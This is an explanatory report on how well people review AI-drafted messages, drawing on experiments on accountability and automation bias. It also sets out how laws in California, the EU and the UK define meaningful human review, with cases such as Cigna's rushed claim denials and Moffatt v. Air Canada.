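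*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the wider research, concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people decided than about a particular outcome. Message queues can easily fail to meet several of these conditions. If reviewers know that their manager wants the queue empty by five o'clock, accountability to that manager encourages them to approve faster. If the manager asks questions only after a complaint, reviewers will mostly look for ways to defend what they did.

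Reviewers can be judged by how they decide, which is called process accountability, or by the result, which is called outcome accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared the two in three studies where people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgments when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Checking a promised return period against the policy is closer to the first kind of task, while deciding whether "we'll take care of it" promises to waive a fee is closer to the second, because it depends on what the customer asked. Requiring reviewers to follow a set procedure may therefore help them catch wrong facts more than it helps them interpret ambiguous promises.

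Recent experiments with AI advice have mostly tested the effect of paying people for accuracy rather than requiring them to explain their decisions. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could see AI advice almost never declined to answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people consulted the AI less, answered more accurately and declined somewhat more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. For a reviewer, declining to answer means passing the message to someone who knows more. Paying for accuracy might encourage this, but a confident draft would probably still discourage it.

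Incentives can also make people rely on a machine more. Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of experiments, in *Human Trust in AI*, describes work by Greiner and colleagues in which people paid for performance followed an algorithm's advice more than people on fixed pay did. The two results are consistent if incentives make people use whatever advice they believe will help them. If so, a bonus for accuracy will make reviewers check an AI's drafts more only if they suspect the drafts are often wrong.

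Two experiments now under way could separate some of these effects. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to vary who takes the blame for an AI's errors, whether anyone monitors performance and whether people can challenge the AI. The experiments run until December 2027, with about 400 participants planned for each.

### Making reviewers write down why

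A stronger measure, tested in a large medical trial, is to make people justify a questionable decision in writing. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an attempt to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds. In one group, clinicians who ordered such a prescription had to type a reason into the patient's record. In an earlier pilot of the method, described in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, clinicians were told that colleagues would be able to see the reason. If they gave none, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If they cancelled the prescription, the request disappeared.

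Over the 18 months of the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in the justification group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The prompt therefore accounts for only about seven of the 18 percentage points. In the pilot, the prompt made no significant difference to prescribing for infections that don't warrant antibiotics. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that prescribing for these infections dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% across everyone in the pilot, whichever prompts they had, so the prompts had little left to improve.

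The effect faded once the prompts stopped. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the same practices for another year. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports that the justification group's inappropriate prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control group's fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. A third group, whose clinicians had received emails comparing them with the best performers, still did significantly better than the controls. In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggest that careful prescribing had become part of these clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the justification group had depended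 on the prompt.

A required reason might work less well in a message queue. The prompt in the trial appeared only when a clinician made a choice that was usually wrong, and the clinician could avoid typing by making the better choice. But most approvals in a queue are right. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 513 messages a day, and 495 of them are harmless. Spending 20 seconds typing a reason for each approval would take almost three hours a day in total, and reviewers would soon start pasting "checked, fine" into the box.

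It also matters which decision requires a written reason. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that a system encourages approval if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation. Fin's form, which has a space for a rejection reason, could have this effect. Asking for reasons only on approval would encourage rejection instead, and reviewers might reject good replies to avoid typing.

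A company could instead ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides a specific warning. If the hold reason quotes the 30-day policy and the reviewer still wants to send the refund, the company could ask on screen who authorised the exception. A colleague can check an answer like "Approved by the returns manager, 3 December", but not "customer service reasons". Someone has to read a sample of the answers, because a reviewer whose reasons go into an unread log is effectively writing for nobody, whereas the clinicians were writing for colleagues who might open the same patient's record.

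### When a second approver helps

Some companies require two people to approve risky messages. If each reviewer catches 80% of bad messages and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of bad messages get past both. In the example, the first reviewer lets 18 of the 90 bad messages through, and a second would reduce that to about four. The second reviewer would spend eight and a half hours a day reading the 513 messages the first approved, or about 36 minutes for each additional bad message stopped.

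Reviewers' mistakes are usually related, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer catches all of the easier half of the bad messages and 60% of the harder half. Each still catches 80% overall, but two together catch 92%, instead of the 96% they would catch if their mistakes were unrelated, so about seven bad messages get through.

Each reviewer may also check less because they expect the other to find any problem. If each catches less than about 55% of bad messages, two reviewers together stop fewer than one who catches 80%. Skitka's report cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

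Skitka tested this directly with 144 students, with one person in half of the crews and two in the other half. The second person made no significant difference to how many events the crew missed or how many wrong instructions it followed. A "Verify" label on every instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must check. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the events they missed. But the two-person crews were a weak form of double-checking, because both people watched the same screen, only one could respond, and the other had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

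Knowing who made the first judgment can also affect the second. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers marked a piece of student work that already had a wrong score. Some believed the score came from an AI, and others believed it came from a colleague. All had a checklist showing which parts of the answer were right. When the score was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave final marks 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. More than half of this difference was linked to seeing the AI as able and responsible. When the score was too high, the source made no difference. The nearest equivalent to a harsh score in a review queue is a machine holding a good reply by mistake, and a second approver may be too willing to accept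 that hold.

Two approvals are more independent if the second person decides before seeing what the first decided, and works from different information. One could check the facts against the order record while the other, who knows the customer, checks whether the reply makes sense. The physicians who signed dictated notes similarly knew the patient, and they removed about half of the errors that the transcriptionists had left. If a manager merely sees "approved by support" above the draft, the second approval may add little more than a name to the log.

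### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but an operator who absorbs blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it at their own expense.

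One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signaled the valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, though the panel's design had misled them. A check mark based only on the drafting model's own record could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

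Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four studies about mistakes in processing bank loans, such as discrimination against applicants. On a 100-point scale, people assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a team member whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was human, even when they imagined being that team member. This was apparently because they saw the AI as having less freedom to choose. The cases were imagined and did not show who had caused the mistake, so the studies do not show that people blame someone they know was powerless.

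Other results differ. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues that Irlenbusch describes, people who delegated a task were punished less for a bad result if they delegated it to a machine. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether judges attract more blame for departing from an algorithm's advice and found no general effect. The first two findings could both hold within one company. A manager who hands the writing to an AI may escape some of the blame, while the reviewer working beside it takes on more. That would be an example of Elish's crumple zone, but neither experiment included both a manager and a reviewer.

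### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Elish's concern is where blame lands after a failure. Ben Green asks whether the person should have been part of the safeguard at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
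2. That condition protects the public only if people can reliably notice bad outputs and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often do no better when the system explains itself.
4. The policies therefore give false reassurance. They make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, and they shift responsibility from agencies and suppliers to frontline staff.

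Green concludes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the evidence from message review supports only in part. Physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors in drafts to patients, but the transcriptionists removed 91% of the serious errors in dictated notes. Oversight can evidently work when people have a source to check against and checking is their main job. Green's conclusion still largely holds, because a company would need to show that its own queue is more like the transcriptionists' work than the physicians'. The fourth premise also needs adjusting somewhat for private companies, which can adopt a drafting AI without anyone's permission. For them, the false reassurance mostly affects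 decisions inside the company, as when a manager agrees to automate refunds because "a person checks everything".

One objection to removing human reviewers is that somebody still has to be responsible by name. A customer who received a wrong promise needs to reach a person who can find out what happened and correct it, and being told "the system decided" doesn't help. tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises organisations that blame an AI for insurance denials their own staff approved in bulk. Removing reviewers could make that excuse easier to use.

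The reply is right about redress, but the named person need not be the one who clicked "approve". The customer needs someone who can honour the refund or apologise for it, and the company needs someone who can change the filter, but a reviewer often has the power to do neither. Naming a manager as the owner of the queue would address both the need for redress and Green's objection that responsibility shifts down to frontline staff.

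### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

A reviewer can still deserve blame. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) states the principle that only people who are able to check can bear responsibility. A reviewer's ability to check the headphone reply depends on five things.

| Condition | What the reviewer needed | A sign that it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The 30-day policy and the delivery date | The hold reason said only "Sensitive topic: refunds" |
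| Time | Long enough to compare them with the reply | A target of 200 messages an hour |
| Competence | Knowledge of the refund rules and who can grant exceptions | No training on refunds |
| Authority | The power to reject the reply or pass it on without being penalised | Poor ratings for reviewers who reject a lot |
| Workable load | A queue that the team can keep up with | A backlog that grows every day |

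Reviewers can have authority on paper that they cannot use in practice. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that companies should name a responsible person, but that nobody will stop a process if they are penalised for it. People can also remain formally responsible after they stop exercising their own judgment. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that psychiatrists may remain liable while the software's output increasingly shapes their decisions.

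Even when all five conditions hold, one wrong approval is weak evidence of carelessness. A good reviewer who catches 80% of bad messages has about an 89% chance of missing at least one of every ten. If the company disciplined reviewers for each miss, it would soon discipline nearly all of them. It would be fairer to ask how the reviewer checked the message. A reviewer who read the policy and misjudged an ambiguous promise made an honest mistake, but one who approved the message unread, despite having the policy on screen, plenty of time and a short queue, did not do the job.

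### What the record should contain

To tell these cases apart afterwards, the company needs more than a name and a time. Suppose the log for the headphone reply contains this entry:

A reviewer approved the draft "You have 60 days to return your headphones…" after it had been on screen for 14 seconds, and it was sent unchanged. The screen showed the reason for the hold, "Sensitive topic: refunds. Risk score: 0.82," but not the refund policy. At the time, 412 messages were waiting.

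Whoever designed the screen and staffed the queue bears most of the responsibility here. The reviewer would have much more to explain if the entry instead showed that the hold reason included a quote from the policy, that three messages were waiting, and that the reviewer approved the reply after two seconds.

Each entry should include the full text of both the draft and the sent message, since an edit to the greeting and an edit to the refund would otherwise look the same. It should also include the hold reason exactly as the reviewer saw it, because a later version of the filter might generate a better one and make the reviewer look negligent. Review time should count only while the message is open, and queue length should be the number of messages waiting when the reviewer decides. The company should also log changes to the filter and staffing, with the name of the person who made them,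 so that the record covers managers' decisions as well as reviewers'.

Such detailed records can also do harm. Keeping them means storing customers' private messages for longer and letting more people see them. Managers may also be tempted to rank reviewers by speed or approval rate, neither of which shows who checks well. Reviewers who know the company times them can leave a message open while they do something else.

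Pressure can make reviewers too strict as well as too lax. Irlenbusch cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers resisted an algorithm's advice more because they felt answerable for the consequences if it was wrong. If a company traces every bad reply to the person who approved it but never checks who blocked a good one, the safest choice for a reviewer is to reject anything doubtful. Customers would then wait longer for answers that were already fine. An audit should therefore include a sample of rejected messages.

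The antibiotics trial suggests that comparing people can be useful if the comparison measures something close to the behavior that needs to change. Its emails told clinicians how often they had prescribed inappropriately. A company could privately tell each reviewer how many planted errors they had caught over several months, next to the figure for the best reviewers. It could use the time and queue records mainly to judge the process, and look at one person's entries only when a particular message went wrong. Reviewers should know in advance what the system records, and be able to add a note when they think a queue has become too long to check properly.

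## Laws and cases on what counts as human review

Whether a person reviewed an AI-written message can change what the law requires of the sender. In California, a clinician's review can remove the duty to tell a patient that AI wrote the message. In Europe, human involvement in a decision affects whether a company may automate it and the company's duties to the person affected. The laws differ in what a reviewer must do, and several don't specify how an organisation should prove that the reviewer did it.

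### A clinician's review in place of a disclaimer

California's AB 3030 comes closest to regulating a message review queue. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, sets out its terms. A health facility, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a human provider or employee. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (Clearpol's guide for nursing homes, *AB 3030*), and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclaimer rule as existing law in August 2026.

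A receptionist's approval does not remove the disclaimer requirement, however carefully the receptionist reads the message. Messages about appointments and bills need no disclaimer, because the law excludes administrative matters from clinical information. A clinic whose AI answers both clinical and administrative questions therefore needs a filter to separate them. A reply about a bill becomes clinical if the AI adds that the patient's test results look normal.

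AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time or require a record of the review. In the planted-error experiment, most of the physicians missed any given error, but under AB 3030 their reading would still have removed the need for a disclaimer. A patient could then receive a wrong answer with no sign that AI had written it.

Under an earlier version of the bill, the disclaimer would have stayed after a review but could have added that a provider had reviewed the message, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version. Patients would then have known both that AI generated the message and that a provider reviewed it. The final law drops the disclaimer from reviewed messages, so they look like any other letter from the doctor. This gives clinics a stronger reason to have clinicians review messages, but also a reason to count a glance as a review.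 The earlier version also ruled out professional discipline based only on a failure to comply, whereas the bill that the California Legislature (2024) passed puts physicians who break the rule under the authority of the state's medical boards.

### European disclosure rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains two disclosure rules that might not apply after human review. Both have been in force since 2 August 2026.

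Article 50(1) covers AI systems that deal directly with people, such as a chatbot or an agent that answers email. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), services that mix AI and human replies must disclose the AI replies unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the customer's main contacts. Disclosure is still required if a person could merely have stepped in.

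A company that builds a support agent for its own use counts as the provider. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies a day, the original filter held 585. The other 9,415 went out without a person seeing them and would need disclosure. The 585 held replies might not need it if reviewers checked them properly. A veto window would not remove the need for disclosure, because it only gives someone the chance to intervene. The simplest solution may be to tell customers at the start that AI writes some of the replies, and to label each email that no person has reviewed.

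Article 50(4) covers text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as a weather service's storm warning on social media. The Commission does not count private correspondence as published, even when it is professional, so a queue of customer emails falls outside this rule. An organisation whose queue also holds public posts of this kind must disclose that AI wrote them unless they have gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

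For that review, the Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar, approving at a glance or relying on another AI's review does not qualify. Editorial control requires the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. If an AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies.

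The European Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission approved the text in July 2026, and its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

### Proving that somebody reviewed the text

Organisations can show that they comply with Article 50(4) by using the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which was drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026. Under the code, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures (European Commission, 2026). Other signatories must keep a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describes the procedures and staff that ensure review before publication. They must also make contact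 details public, but they do not have to document each review.

The code therefore sets a much stricter standard for the review than for the proof. A city that posts 200 AI-written safety notices a month could satisfy the code with a good policy and a list of trained staff, and still have no evidence that anyone checked the facts in a particular notice. If someone complained about that notice, the city would have trouble showing that the official's approval was more than cursory. The code allows signatories to record more about each review, and such a city would be wise to do so.

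The code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that organisations that do not sign may face more requests for information. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

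### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14, the AI Act's main rule on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover most message queues, such as one for an AI that answers questions about deliveries. If an AI ranks job applicants, however, Article 14 would apply to the ranking even if the only visible output were a rejection email.

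The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also allow them to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

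None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys. The amending regulation (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) exempts most systems already on the market before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

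*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for making providers responsible for countering automation bias, because this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter must review per hour. Awareness of the bias is also only a partial remedy, as Skitka found with students. Article 26 of the Act partly fills the gap by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement follows the same delayed timetable.

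### Meaningful involvement in a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The right concerns the decision itself, whoever writes the message announcing it. Being refused a loan usually counts as a significant effect, while being refused a return of headphones probably does not.

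A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Reviewing a message is different from reviewing the decision it announces. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and a language model drafts the letter. An employee corrects the applicant's name, softens the tone and approves the letter. The employee has reviewed the letter carefully but had no part in the decision. To be meaningfully involved, they would need to see the application and be able to grant the loan.

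The EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of automated decisions in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A loan applicant asked SCHUFA about their score after a lender refused them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the lender would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

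By the same reasoning, a supplier whose model recommends which insurance claims to refuse might be making automated decisions if the insurer's reviewers nearly always follow its recommendations. But the Court did not say what rate of agreement would be too high, and a high rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate.

#### The UK's new definition

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. A company that makes such a decision must inform the person, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention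 if they ask. Meaningful involvement therefore mostly determines whether a company in the UK owes people these safeguards, while in the EU it can determine whether the company may make the decision that way at all.

In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the new rules in a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO took comments until 29 May (Hogan Lovells, 2026), so the final wording may differ. The law firm Wiggin notes that the draft defines "decision" broadly, which makes it harder for a company to argue that its software only makes suggestions.

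Lawyers advising companies focus on the reviewer's power to change a decision. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a person with discretion to alter a decision with one who rubber-stamps it. Chambers and Partners, discussing the regulator's warning to employers that recruit with AI, adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A manager who is only copied on a rejection email would not meet that requirement.

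Many organisations may not meet the standard of meaningful human involvement in practice. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply such involvement inconsistently.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Police reports are a fuller example of human review, because they have a named reviewer, a signature and a recording to check against. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. Prosecutors may rely on the report, so a mistake can do far more harm than a wrong refund. According to Axon's account in Police Magazine, officers must edit the draft, add key information and sign off on its accuracy before another person reviews it.

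Axon has added two features to make officers read the draft. The first, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, leaves blanks that the officer has to fill in with missing details. The second can insert deliberate errors for the officer to find and remove. Both make it harder to submit a draft without opening it, but neither ensures that the officer checks the facts. An officer can jump from blank to blank. Deliberate errors, as in baggage screening, are useful only if they resemble real ones, because an officer can spot an absurd sentence without noticing that the draft attributes one person's words to another.

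There is little evidence on how well officers check AI-drafted reports. Axon had 24 experts, including district attorneys, blindly compare reports written with and without Draft One. The AI-assisted reports did as well or better on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. Those criteria do not include accuracy against the recording, and a report can be neutral and coherent but wrong about who threw the first punch.

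A 2025 investigation by the digital rights group EFF found that Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, kept no record of which parts the AI wrote and which the officer added. This made it impossible to tell how often officers corrected mistakes or approved drafts by reflex. An opinion piece in Policing Insight reports that some police chiefs did not know which reports had begun as AI drafts, because officers pasted the text into their own reports.

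#### California's requirement to keep the first draft

California's SB 524 requires police to disclose in a report that they used AI to write it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a news story carried by Caribbean Focus. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also describes a signature verifying that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

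Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification of accuracy, but EFF points out that California went further by also requiring that the first draft be saved. The signature makes the officer answerable for the report, but it doesn't show whether the officer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the draft. With the saved draft, someone else can check how well the officer reviewed it. Suppose an auditor compares 100 first drafts with the recordings and finds 40 factual errors, 30 of which no longer appear in the signed reports. The officers then caught 75% of the errors. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for dictated notes.

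The law makes it possible to measure how much officers change the first draft, but does not require anyone to do so. A defence lawyer will probably look at the first draft only in a client's case, and if the officer left that draft unchanged, it may have been right. The requirement has also put pressure on Axon because, as EFF notes, it designed Draft One without a log of who wrote what.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

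The best-known dispute over rushed review concerns health insurance claims in the United States. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the procedure the doctor had billed for. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

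At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so a doctor could have opened a few files and signed the rest unread. Either way, doctors can have looked at very few patients' records.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it used the tool for common, low-cost procedures to pay doctors faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, but a patient whose insurer refuses a claim after treatment may still have to pay the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI also makes little difference to whether the review was adequate, because the doctors were approving a machine's proposed decisions, and each approval sent a denial to a patient.

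In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The surviving claims include the argument that the insurance plans promised a medical director's decision on medical necessity but Cigna's process did not provide one. The judge decided only whether the claims could go forward if the allegations were true, and did not find that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per insurance claim or that any particular denial was wrong.

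California has since made the reviewer's task more explicit. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health plan may deny covered care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes that decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, very little of which appears in a matching pair of billing codes.

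### Air Canada and the message nobody reviewed

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot answered a customer without human review. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

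British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member found this argument remarkable because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The member concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

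Air Canada would probably still have had to pay if an employee had approved the same answer, because the promise would still have come from the airline. A record of careful review might have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care, while a record of two-second approvals would have helped Moffatt. The tribunal also rejected the airline's defence that the answer linked to the correct policy. A company should therefore not expect to be protected by attaching its full terms to a wrong reply, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

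In both cases, the customers took action against the company rather than an individual doctor or website employee. The cases show how review can fail, but not how often. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a clear loss, while a customer who trusts a wrong answer and never finds out does not sue. Cigna's 300,000 denials show the scale of its process, but how many of those claims should have been paid is unknown. Even a count of successful lawsuits would depend on how many people noticed the error, kept evidence and thought the money worth the trouble.

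### Time, information and authority compared

The laws ask for different things from a reviewer, and none of them sets a minimum time.

| Rule | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (messages to patients) | No minimum | Must read and review the message | Licensed or certified health care provider |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) (published text) | Before publication | Substance of the text, including its facts | Editors must be able to approve, alter or reject it |
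| AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | While the system is in use | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Power to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 (significant decisions) | No minimum | All the relevant data | Power and competence to change the decision |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D (significant decisions) | Before the decision takes effect | Enough for meaningful involvement | Power to change the outcome |
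| California SB 524 (police reports) | No minimum | Contents and facts of the report | The officer who prepared the report signs it |
| California SB 1120 (health plan denials) | No minimum | Recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances | Qualified health professional makes the decision |

The rules differ most in what information the reviewer must consider. A clinician could satisfy the wording of AB 3030 by reading the message without opening the patient's record. A reviewer who saw only the message would not meet the GDPR guidelines or SB 1120. Someone who carefully read only the headphone reply would have done what AB 3030 requires of a clinician, but could not have known that the return period was wrong.

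The rules on reviewers' authority are clearer, but they concern formal powers, which a reviewer with a target of 200 messages an hour may be unable to use. Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires "necessary support", comes closest to addressing workload, but it does not apply yet.

A fixed minimum review time would be hard to write into law, since a one-line confirmation needs less reading than a diagnosis. But a short enough time can still prove that a review did not happen. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, which is about five words in 1.2 seconds and 68 words in 17 seconds, the time per message under the looser filter in the earlier example. If the average reply in that queue ran to 150 words, the reviewers could not have read most of it, let alone compared it with the refund policy. A company can make this calculation from its own logs before a court asks for them.
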